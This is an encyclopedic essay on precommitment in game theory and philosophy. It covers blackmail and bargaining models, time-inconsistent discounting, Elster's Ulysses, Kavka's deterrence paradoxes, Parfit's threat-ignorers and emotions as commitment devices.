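# Precommitment by changing oneself, and whether the result is still the same agent's strategy

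## What it means to bind one's future self

Precommitment means fixing now what one will do later in a specified circumstance, because one might otherwise choose differently when it arises. Economists began to analyse it in 1956, in work on bargaining, where a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, and in work on self-control, where a person guards against wishes she expects to have later. Philosophers and decision theorists took up the subject because, oddly, an agent in the strategic cases can benefit from making certain that it will do something that would bring it only loss at the time.

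Blackmail is a simple instance. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron threatens to make it public unless she pays him. Exposure would ruin them both. Blackmail here means only a demand backed by a threat that would hurt both sides if carried out. The table gives the baron's payoff first and the countess's second.

| | Baron stays silent | Baron reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Countess pays | (10, −10) | (−90, −110) |
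| Countess refuses | (0, 0) | (−100, −100) |

The figures come from *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong that models both parties as algorithms. A payment moves 10 units from the countess to the baron, exposure takes 100 from each of them, and each entry is the sum of the changes that occurred. The countess moves first, and the baron sees what she has done before deciding whether to expose her.

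### Why the threat fails

Game theorists solve a sequence of moves like this by backward induction. They work out what the last mover would do in each position he might face, then what the earlier mover should do given that. If the countess refuses, the baron gets 0 by staying silent and −100 by revealing, so he stays silent. If she pays, he gets 10 by staying silent and −90 by revealing, so he still stays silent. The countess can work this out before she decides. Since he will stay silent either way, she would lose 10 by paying and nothing by refusing. She therefore refuses, he stays silent, and the game ends at (0, 0).

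The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) singles out threats of this type, in which the threatener has no incentive to carry out the act before or after the event. He does have an incentive to bind himself to do so, because he gets what he wants from the threat, not from carrying it out. A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out, but the baron's own preferences give the countess reason to believe he won't.

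Suppose she puts probability p on exposure if she refuses and probability q on exposure if she pays. Her expected loss is 100p if she refuses and 10 + 100q if she pays, so she should pay only if p exceeds q by more than 0.1. A baron with a one-in-eight chance of flying into a rage and telling everyone can therefore collect his money if payment reliably calms him, but he collects nothing if he will gossip whatever she does. The threat works only if his conduct depends on hers, which is why Schelling held that a threatener must commit himself to a conditional choice rather than a single act.

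A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet, including situations that never come about. The countess moves once and has two strategies, pay or refuse. The baron has four, since he can combine either response to payment with either response to refusal. He wants her to expect the strategy "silent if she pays, reveal if she refuses".

If she does expect that and pays, neither of them can gain by switching strategy alone. She would fall from −10 to −100, and he already has 10, his highest possible payoff. This combination is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on what the baron would do after a refusal that never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the concept's neglect of such positions as a reason for a stricter test, subgame perfection. Choices off the path of play matter because they explain why play takes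 the path it does. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be in equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any point where a player might have to move. After a refusal, only the baron's decision remains, and he would lose 100 by revealing, so his blackmail strategy fails the test. The only combination that passes is the one that backward induction found, in which he stays silent whatever happens and she refuses.

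### What happens when one of them is bound

If the baron is bound to reveal after a refusal and the countess knows it, she compares −10 with −100 and pays, so the result is (10, −10). The baron never has to carry out the threat, so the harm it would do him doesn't affect the outcome. He would still finish with 10 if exposure left him 1,000 worse off instead of 100. Schelling noted the paradox that a threat is less likely to be carried out when it is more certain that a refusal would trigger it.

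The countess can bind herself too. If she is bound to refuse, and the baron learns this before he binds himself, a binding threat can bring him only exposure and −100. He has no reason to make one, and they stay at (0, 0). An unbound baron would have left her with 0 anyway, so her binding protects her only against a baron who can bind himself.

She might do it by making surrender worse for herself. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on threats, describes a target who announces in public that she will never give in, so that she would lose credibility if she did. On the figures above, that loss has to exceed 90. Otherwise, if the baron is certain to reveal, the countess would still rather pay 10 and lose her credibility than suffer the 100.

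Each may also be bound without knowing that the other is. Then she refuses, he reveals, and both end at −100. Schelling imagined bargainers who write to each other under a custom that makes an offer final when its author signs it, although the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, the two are stuck in incompatible positions and there is no sale. The baron stands to win 10 or lose 100, so a one-in-eleven chance that the countess has already bound herself is enough to cancel his expected gain.

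### Three meanings of the word

Writers use "precommitment" to mean changing one's situation, changing oneself, or letting others know what one will do. The baron could do any one of these without the others.

Suppose he signs an enforceable bond under which he forfeits 101 if he stays silent after a refusal. Silence is then worth −101 to him and revealing is worth −100, so he will reveal, for ordinary reasons. The bond is a commitment device, an outside arrangement that penalizes or removes an option. Some devices leave the agent nothing to decide. *Commitment* (Skyrms 2012) begins with the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off a catastrophic nuclear explosion if an enemy attacks or if anyone tampers with it.

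Or the baron can leave the world as it is and work on himself. He might nurse his pride until revenge on a woman who refuses him is worth more than 100 to him. He might train himself to do what he has announced without reopening the question. Binding, in the strict sense, is the capacity to make one's later self execute a plan without deciding afresh, and self-alteration is binding that works through a change in one's own desires, dispositions, decision procedure or program. (A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.)

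Changing one's situation and changing oneself can be similar ways to commit, as a textbook example shows. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) discusses nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement, and notes that plaintiffs can benefit from sinking costs early or having certain non-monetary payoffs. The defendant has reason to take a plaintiff seriously if he has already paid his lawyer, which changes his situation, or if he enjoys a fight in court, which is a difference in his preferences.

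A payoff table can show no difference between a bond and a changed desire. If the countess refuses, a bond of 101 and a thirst for revenge worth 101 each make revealing better than silence by exactly one unit, so she faces the same prospect either way. Payoffs in game theory represent everything a player cares about, and changing them creates a new game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory accordingly describes people who hope to escape an inefficient game through nobler reasoning as proposing to turn themselves into different kinds of agents.

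The table would not show a change in how the baron decides if what he wants stayed the same. Backward induction assumes that each player takes the option with the highest payoff at every point he reaches. The baron violates that assumption if he still counts exposure as −100 but reveals anyway because he said he would.

Binding oneself is also different from letting others know about it. The baron may already be vengeful and need only prove it. If he binds himself and the countess never finds out, he gains nothing from her, but if he bluffs and she believes him, he gains the full 10 without being bound. *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, offers two tests for cases in which another party anticipates the agent's choice. A precommitment brings its reward if that party can read it, and it binds the agent if the agent actually follows through. The entry also distinguishes formal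 from effective precommitment. Formal precommitment consists of legible steps such as making a public statement, leaving a deposit or rewriting one's source code. Effective precommitment is the idea that in a deterministic world an agent has always been committed to whatever it will do, so it never becomes precommitted in this sense.

Practical advice on threats tends not to distinguish these meanings. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener: to bind oneself irrevocably, to put up forfeits, to leave the victim unsure what would be rational, and to appear irrational or, as with Hitler, to be irrational. Forfeits change the threatener's situation, while real irrationality is a fact about the threatener. Pretending to be irrational affects only the victim's beliefs,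 so the threatener can still back down.

### Predictors, and two theories of choice

Someone can know what the baron will do without any signal from him. A predictor is another party that reliably forecasts the agent's choice and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. A countess who has known the baron for twenty years, and can tell a vengeful man from one who only blusters, is a predictor in a limited way.

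The standard philosophical case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

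Two theories of rational choice disagree here. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking the other box adds $1,000 in either case, so CDT recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, the expected value is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness.

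Once the countess has refused, CDT and EDT both favour the baron's silence. Revealing would cause him a loss of 100, and because he already knows her choice, his own act would give him no further evidence about it. A baron who follows either theory therefore goes without the 10 that a man certain to reveal would have collected. Before he makes the demand, both theories favour becoming such a man, if he can do so with little loss and she will notice.

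So the advice for the earlier time conflicts with the advice for the later one. Causal theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box, even when that disposition produces the act.

### The two questions

It is in the baron's interest today to be someone who will reveal tomorrow, but tomorrow it will be in his interest to stay silent. He can solve this problem with a bond or a machine, but without one he can only bind himself by changing himself. A bare decision seems to leave him free to decide again tomorrow, with the same reasons for silence that undermined the threat, and few people can acquire a desire simply because it would be useful to have.

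Suppose he manages it anyway. We can then add a first move to the game, in which he chooses whether to bind himself. If he does, the countess pays and he gets 10; otherwise, she refuses and he gets 0. Backward induction on this longer game selects binding. The calm baron's best strategy from the beginning was therefore "bind yourself, then reveal if she refuses", and on this reading the vengeful baron only carries out what the calm one chose.

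This reading assumes that the earlier and the later baron are one player. That is easy to accept if he has signed a bond, because when he reveals, he still wants what he always wanted and only faces a new penalty. If he has altered himself, he may have different desires or a different way of deciding, and a game theorist could just as well model him as a second player whom the first has put in his place. It is then unclear whether the bound strategy is still the earlier agent's own or that of a changed agent.

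## 1956 to 1979: binding by changing the situation

The first theorists of precommitment mostly wrote about changing an agent's situation while leaving the agent unchanged. Two unrelated articles, both usually dated to 1956, opened the subject. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955; the journal volume covers 1955 and 1956) described a consumer who can foresee that he will abandon his own plans. Thomas Schelling wrote about negotiators who want someone else to give way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice, and wrote it up after moving to Yale.

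### Why a consumer departs from his own plan

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period, like a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. He ranks the possible ways of spreading it by adding up the satisfaction each would bring at every moment, with a weight for how far off that moment is. Strotz wrote the value of a consumption path C, judged from date τ, as

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

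Here u is the satisfaction the person gets at date t. The weight λ depends only on the distance between t and the present date τ, and it equals 1 when t is the present. Strotz's example was a glass of champagne on September 26. If the person values it because that is his birthday, that reason belongs in u and counts equally all year. If he values it less in March because September is six months away, that reason belongs in λ, and the weight on the champagne rises as the day approaches.

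On the first day, his best plan spreads the stock so that consuming a little more would add the same discounted satisfaction at every date. When he reconsiders a month later, every remaining date is a month closer and has a new weight, so a different plan may be best, even if he correctly forecast what he would want and could consume.

The reversal occurs, for example, when a person can have either 10 units of satisfaction at time 1 or 15 at time 2, and gives half weight to everything later than now.

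| Judged from | 10 at time 1 | 15 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Time 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

At time 0 he plans to wait for the 15. At time 1 the 10 is available immediately and no longer discounted, so he takes it.

Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate rules this out in general. The weight on a reward has to follow λ(t) = kᵗ, so that the relative importance of two dates never changes. If the person in the example halved the value of a reward for each period of delay, he would value the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 3.75 from time 0, and at 10 and 7.5 from time 1, so he would prefer the 10 both times. Strotz called this the harmony case.

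Strotz supposed that most of us are born giving too much weight to the near future, which would explain why people resolve to start saving next month. He also pointed to credit sales with nothing due for two months, and to the US Army's custom of giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. These everyday observations fit his hypothesis, but he did not measure anyone's discounting.

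### To bind oneself or to plan around oneself

Strotz used "spendthrift" for a person who never notices the conflict and keeps making plans and breaking them. A person who does notice it can precommit by closing off the later option or arranging a penalty for taking it. Or he can do what Strotz called consistent planning, rejecting any plan he knows he will not follow and choosing the best of those that remain.

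Adding a third option to the example, 6 units at time 0, shows the difference. The spendthrift turns down the 6 because he expects to get the 15, which is worth 7.5 to him at time 0. But at time 1 he takes the 10, which was worth only 5 to him at time 0. The consistent planner predicts that he would do the same, so he accepts the 6. If he could bind himself to wait, he would get the option worth 7.5 instead of the 6, so at time 0 he should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 for a way to bind himself.

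The penalty need not be large. At time 1 he values the 10 at 2.5 more than the 15, so any immediate fine above 2.5 will make him wait. A fine due at time 2 would have to exceed 5, because he will discount the fine as well.

Strotz thought people bind themselves like this all the time. They buy insurance policies and join Christmas savings clubs at rates of return that are hard to justify otherwise. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although nine would have let him earn interest. He held that precommitment is always the preferred strategy when there is no uncertainty. He explained that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

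Strotz concluded that a consistent planner who cannot bind himself acts as if he discounted at a constant rate, the rate at which his true discount weights are falling at the present moment. This result assumes that the planner can control his consumption over a very short interval and divide it within that interval. Strotz acknowledged that the theory becomes more complex if a person chooses only one period's consumption at a time.

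Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists, most notably Strotz, had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. The complaint has some merit, because Strotz's consumer does not struggle against temptation at time 1. Taking the 10 is the better choice by the weights he has then, and Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in it.

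### Binding oneself against an opponent

Schelling was interested in commitments that work by changing what another person does, whereas a consumer who locks up his savings benefits even if nobody else knows. In Schelling's main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. It is easier to convince someone of a true statement than a false one, so the buyer makes the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

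Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which covers accidents that one party could still have prevented after the other no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield to avoid a crash if he realizes that the first driver cannot stop.

The seller may be able to get the buyer released from the bet, though. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Once the third party accepts, the bargaining starts again. The penalty therefore binds only if the person entitled to it is hard to reach or has his own reasons to hold firm. Schelling suggested betting with many people, because bringing them all into the negotiation would be costly. He also imagined firms that specialize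 in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Loss of reputation can also serve as the penalty, provided outsiders can observe both the opening demand and the final settlement. A union has a reason to stand firm if retreating would damage its reputation in its other negotiations. An employer can weaken this commitment by insisting on secrecy, or by adding fringe benefits that make the settlement hard to compare with the demand.

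The buyer can also delegate the bargaining to an agent. If the agent's board of directors has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, his orders prevent him from offering more. Delegation can also work because the agent has different incentives from the person he represents. Schelling's example was a motor insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

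Being out of reach can also help. A kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he has no way to contact the victim's family, and Schelling proposed, as a perhaps impractical remedy, a law confining all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs. A countess who leaves for an unknown address may prevent the baron's threat, but only if she goes before he commits himself. If she leaves later, she misses the message and he exposes them both.

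Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment. The victim knows this in advance, so every loophole the threatener leaves himself makes the threat less credible. The threat is more credible if he ties it to visible acts and defines precisely what will set it off. Dividing it into smaller threats can also help. A donor country may be unwilling to end all aid over a misuse of funds, but it can plausibly cut a little for each small misuse, and carrying out the first cuts makes the later ones easier to believe.

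People also need a way to commit themselves when they want to reassure someone. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to an act that could expose him to blackmail, or to commit one in front of his captor. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Without one, theory alone cannot predict who wins a negotiation, because the result depends on who happens to have a commitment device and whether the other side understands it.

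### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reprinted and developed the essay. He distinguished a threat from a warning, which only informs someone of what one would have reason to do anyway, such as calling the police on a trespasser. He also asked whether a person can threaten that he will "probably" do something. If the threatener keeps any choice, he will have no incentive to act when the time comes, so the probability cannot be a forecast of his own decision and must come from something outside his control.

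Suppose the baron gives his evidence to a machine that destroys it if the countess pays. If she refuses, the machine has a 20% chance of exposing the affair and otherwise destroys the evidence. She now loses 20 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she pays. The threat works as well as a certain one, and it is much safer for him if he has misjudged her, because he loses 20 on average when she refuses instead of 100. He can therefore tolerate any chance below one in three that she will refuse regardless, whereas with a certain threat the limit was one in eleven.

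In a 1959 lecture on blackmail, part of a Boston series called "The Art of Coercion", Ellsberg worked out how likely punishment must be for a threat to succeed. He modelled blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts. The victim's payoffs determine her critical risk, the probability of punishment at which she is indifferent between resisting and complying. If complying is sure to prevent punishment, the critical risk is her loss from complying divided by her loss from being punished. For the countess it is 10/100, so she pays once she thinks the chance of exposure after a refusal exceeds 10%.

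The baron needs a higher risk of exposure if he demands more. At a price of 50, she would refuse to pay unless that risk was above 50%. With a worse punishment, he can succeed at a lower risk. If her loss from exposure were 1,000, a risk just above 1% would be enough, unless she found the threat too extreme to believe. She can raise the threshold by reducing the harm exposure would do. If she told her family first and cut her loss to 40, the baron would need a risk above 25%.

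The payoffs and risks in this arithmetic are subjective estimates, and Ellsberg concluded that blackmail is an art. He did not claim that the arithmetic would make anyone a successful blackmailer.

Schelling's historical examples show how commitment could have given someone an advantage, but they are weak evidence that it did. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his bargaining theory, argues that he misrepresented the dynamics of Cuba and Vietnam, two of his illustrations, because he relied on the language of microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. Schelling himself admitted in 1956 that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using a visible tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

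### Elster on Ulysses

The work on bargaining overlapped with the work on self-control. Schelling cited the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who observed that a dieter who distrusts himself can accept a wager that he will keep to his diet. The dieter's opponent is then his own future self, a theme Schelling returned to in his later writing on divided selves. Strotz had opened his article with the lines in the *Odyssey* where Ulysses asks to be bound so that he cannot move, and to be bound tighter if he begs for release.

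The philosopher Jon Elster made that story the model case in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that people are imperfectly rational because they can make good plans but are liable to abandon them through weakness of will. In his view, they can achieve rationality indirectly by guarding against the weakness they foresee. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) sets out two conditions from Elster's account. First, the agent's present act must remove some of her later alternatives without adding new ones. Second, binding herself must be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without being bound. Ulysses meets both conditions. The ropes remove the option of going to the Sirens, and letting sailors tie him up is easier than hearing the song and staying aboard by willpower.

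Penalties fit the first condition less neatly. Elster also discussed a smoker who tells her friends she is quitting, so that a relapse would embarrass her. She can still smoke, so the condition holds only if we count smoking without embarrassment as an alternative she has lost.

On Elster's conception of preference, as Verbeek reports it, a mere decision does not bind a person. A person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. Verbeek imagines Ulysses walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses wants to go home now but expects to prefer the bar when his friends call him over. If he does prefer it then, he will go in, whatever he decided earlier. The decision leaves him all his alternatives, so he has to alter them physically or socially, for example by taking another road.

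The philosopher Scott Shapiro tried to bring decisions within this framework by arguing that a genuine decision does remove the other option. Verbeek objects that deciding would then cure weakness of will, since anyone who truly decided to do the right thing would always do it. We also couldn't criticize Ulysses for deciding to go home and then spending the night at the bar, because we would have to conclude that he had never really decided. Verbeek's own objection to Elster is that Elster gives the earlier decision no weight as a reason for going home. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Verbeek refuses to define preference as choice. If a preference is instead a judgment that one thing is better than another, a person can choose against it, and Elster's exclusion of mere decisions no longer follows from the meaning of "preference".

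In 1979 Elster suggested that a democratic electorate might bind itself as Ulysses did, by requiring large majorities to amend its constitution or by leaving interest rates to a central bank so that it would not be tempted to meddle with them. Spinoza had already compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster partly withdrew the suggestion, because the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities. When a constitution restrains people who were never asked, the comparison fails, since Ulysses and Spinoza's kings restrained themselves.

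### Whose strategy it is

The same doubt hardly arises about the individual cases. The man with the bet turns down a price of $17,000 because it would cost him $22,000, and he would have turned down any other house on the same grounds. Ulysses at the mast still wants to go to the Sirens but can't. As with the baron's bond, the options or payoffs have changed but the way of deciding has not, so there is little temptation to credit the strategy to anyone but the person who arranged it.

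Both founders, Schelling and Strotz, did mention changes to the person. Schelling wrote that a man might evade extortion by drugging his brain, isolating himself, having his assets impounded or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. These were equivalent for Schelling's purposes because each leaves the man unable to comply. Strotz thought that childhood training can change some people's tastes so thoroughly that the discounting they were born with is no longer their own. Others, he thought, learn only to behave consistently and still binge occasionally.

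Strotz also described the ordinary consumer as a different person each day, with the same discount function moved forward in time. He compared the consumer to a family in which the eldest brother controls the income from an estate and dies at the end of the year, leaving the next brother in charge. He therefore asked which self's wishes should count, for instance when someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, but thought the question might be unanswerable. In practice, he would let a man bind his future selves if the arrangement began a couple of years later, because someone with no immediate pleasure at stake can judge fairly between his 1960 self and his 1970 self.

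## 1978 to 1988: binding by changing oneself

A threatener who would not carry out a threat himself can hand the decision to a vengeful person or to a machine. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, added a third candidate, the threatener's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate. He asked whether a good person may alter himself in this way, and whether he can make the threat sincere without doing so.

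### Kavka's paradoxes

In Kavka's example, a nuclear power called N believes that only the threat of retaliation will stop its rival from attacking. It expects the rival to detect a bluff through leaks or espionage. N also knows that it should not retaliate if attacked, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

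Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions. The defender probably cannot prevent a terrible and unjust offence unless he intends to harm innocent people if it happens. That intention would very likely deter the offence. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, with the retaliation doing roughly as much as the offence or less. And if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

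He combined these conditions with a moral assumption. When enormous harm is at stake, and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the proviso so that even people who think deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong could accept the assumption.

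Suppose the attack and the retaliation would each do 100 units of harm, and that the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 1%. The expected harm is 50 units without the intention and 2 with it, even counting the retaliation. N should therefore form the intention. But if the attack comes, retaliating adds another 100 units of harm and achieves too little to justify it. The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong.

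Most people believe that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. A man who plans a murder seems no better if his victim dies of a heart attack first, and a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems no better if the insult never comes. Kavka replied that intentions ordinarily matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention affects what someone else does. If the deterrence succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. The defender may want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

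But a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention, which is the second paradox. He is not moral unless he treats the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for him, and he is not rational if he does so but is still disposed to retaliate. He could swear to retaliate, but Kavka considered this only an attempt to form the intention. Even if the oath disposed him to retaliate, the disposition would not be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to rest on one's reasons for doing the act, and the defender's reasons for retaliating are insufficient even though he has excellent reasons for having the intention.

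A vengeful leader who wants to punish the attacker, however much this harms others, has no such difficulty, so he can do the right thing when a better person can't. This contradicts the common belief that an act is right if and only if a good person would do it.

The good defender's only remaining option is to change himself by starting some process, such as a programme of re-education, that will make him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compared him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Both treat themselves as objects for outside influences to shape. The third paradox is that it can be morally right for a rational and good person to try to corrupt himself.

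The defender also takes the unusual risk of becoming a person who kills on purpose. A mild-mannered youth takes the same kind of risk by joining a violent gang, whereas someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing a pedestrian by accident.

One objection is that bluffing would be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka answered that a defender can bluff while he tries to change, and keep bluffing if he fails. When the offence is terrible enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. He also considered a defender who is already corrupt enough to retaliate, as the nuclear powers may be. That defender doesn't need to bluff, and by the same reasoning he would be wrong to reform.

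Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity, since a person who does what is justified keeps his integrity. Kavka thought this was true only if acting wrongly is the only way to lose virtue. The defender does nothing wrong when he begins his re-education, but it later makes him a worse person. Kavka also credited Donald Regan with a shorter argument for the third paradox, in which a villain threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. This argument does not depend on a theory of intention, so rejecting Kavka's second paradox is not enough to avoid the third.

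Kavka admitted that bluffing is usually a promising option and that few real situations would meet all his conditions. But some writers on strategy claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate, and Kavka thought that if they were right, the balance of terror might be one such situation. The philosopher David Lewis, who took Kavka's side in *Devil's Bargains*, cautioned that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. Kavka found no entirely satisfactory solution. One can avoid the paradoxes by judging acts only by their consequences, or by judging only people's characters and wills, but he thought either view too one-sided for most of us to accept.

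### A drug against threats

In a footnote, Kavka mentioned that the defender could make himself irrational instead of wicked, but he thought this less likely to succeed. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a case in which making oneself irrational works. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may well kill one child to show that he is serious.

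The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He declares that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Nothing the robber does can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he hardly seems able to note down a number plate. The man might hurt someone while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, so this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

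Parfit called the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". Schelling had listed both drugging one's brain and breaking one's hand as ways of becoming unable to comply. Threats and pain no longer give Parfit's man a motive to open the safe, so he does not need to become physically unable to open it.

The robber has to believe in the change, and a sober man might fake madness. In the story, torture is a test that a pretender would probably fail.

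Parfit concluded that any plausible theory of rationality would favour taking the drug, although the man's acts under its influence are very irrational. He called this rational irrationality. He denied that the acts become rational because the drug was worth taking. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. Parfit told the story in the first person throughout, so the man who drinks the drug and the man who raves are both "I".

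### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The drug protects the man from threats by wrecking his judgement in general. Parfit then considered narrower changes in people who otherwise never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He also assumed they are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another, perhaps because someone has invented cheap and accurate lie detectors.

A person in this world can gain by becoming what Parfit called a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when it hurts him. He still makes only threats that he expects to benefit from. He might use his new disposition only to deter aggression, but he could also threaten to withdraw from any joint project unless he gets the largest share, and everyone would believe him and give in.

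In Parfit's example, two people live on a desert island. One has made himself a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. He makes the other work as his slave by threatening to explode it. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, because otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing.

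The slave's remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, who disregards threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. Once the bomber can see the change, he has no reason to threaten, because the slave would refuse and the bomber would then have to blow them both up. The remedy depends on timing, because the bomber could have guarded against it by threatening in advance to disregard any such change. Parfit noted that the bomber had foolishly failed to do so.

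The slave may have to change his beliefs about rationality as well as his disposition. Parfit supposed that a person might be unable to ignore threats reliably unless he believed that ignoring them was always rational. To acquire this belief because it would be useful, he might have to pay a hypnotist, who would also have to make him forget the treatment, since remembering why he held the belief would undermine it.

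The protection can still fail. In Parfit's continuation of the story, the bomber briefly forgets that the slave has changed and demands a coconut under the usual threat. The slave refuses, and the bomber blows them both up. Parfit held that refusing was irrational because it was disastrous for the slave and better for no one, even though acquiring the belief behind the refusal had been rational.

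He nevertheless judged that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best to ignore threats and keep promises. Keeping promises lets people join agreements that benefit everyone, and ignoring threats protects them from enslavement. He thought these benefits would heavily outweigh the risks. In the countess's case, that depends on how often the baron forgets that she has changed. She loses 10 each time he threatens her if she always gives in, and 100 each time he forgets if she always ignores threats. Ignoring threats is better for her as long as he forgets on fewer than one in ten of the occasions when he would otherwise have collected.

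Parfit (2001) later wrote that, without transparency, it would be best merely to appear to have these dispositions, which for a threatener means bluffing.

### Anger as a commitment

Parfit imagined lie detectors that would make people's commitments believable, and two economists argued that emotions could partly do the same. Jack Hirshleifer stated the idea in the title of a 1987 essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Robert Frank developed it in a 1987 article and in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) summarizes Frank's account as saying that people think twice before taking advantage of someone they believe could get angry. Angry people will accept a loss to hurt those who have wronged them, but a reputation for anger can still leave them better off because it prevents some of the wrongs.

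A strong sense of honour could have the same effect, if a man would rather suffer a loss than let an insult pass. Neither trait requires planning. Kavka's defender and Parfit's slave decide to change themselves, but a man may have inherited his temper or acquired it as a child, in which case no earlier, calmer self chose the commitment.

The theory holds only if other people can recognize the trait before they decide how to treat its owner, and if people who have it really do retaliate. The first condition is hard to meet because a person usually becomes angry only after someone has wronged him. Others have to predict his anger while he is still calm.

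The demands are easier to examine in the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on bargaining. One player, the proposer, offers a division of some money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues used €9 and let the proposer offer the responder either €5 or €2 and keep the rest. A responder who cares only about money should accept the €2. But if the proposer knows that the responder would reject €2 in anger, he will offer €5.

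If proposers could recognize such people perfectly, those who reject low offers would receive €5 and everyone else €2. But a mimic who only looked ready to reject would also receive €5. If a proposer offered €2 anyway, the mimic would take it, while the truly angry responder would reject it and get nothing. Mimics would therefore do at least as well as the people they copied. As mimics became more common, looking ready to reject would become a less reliable sign that someone would do so. Proposers would return to low offers, and anyone who still rejected them would get nothing.

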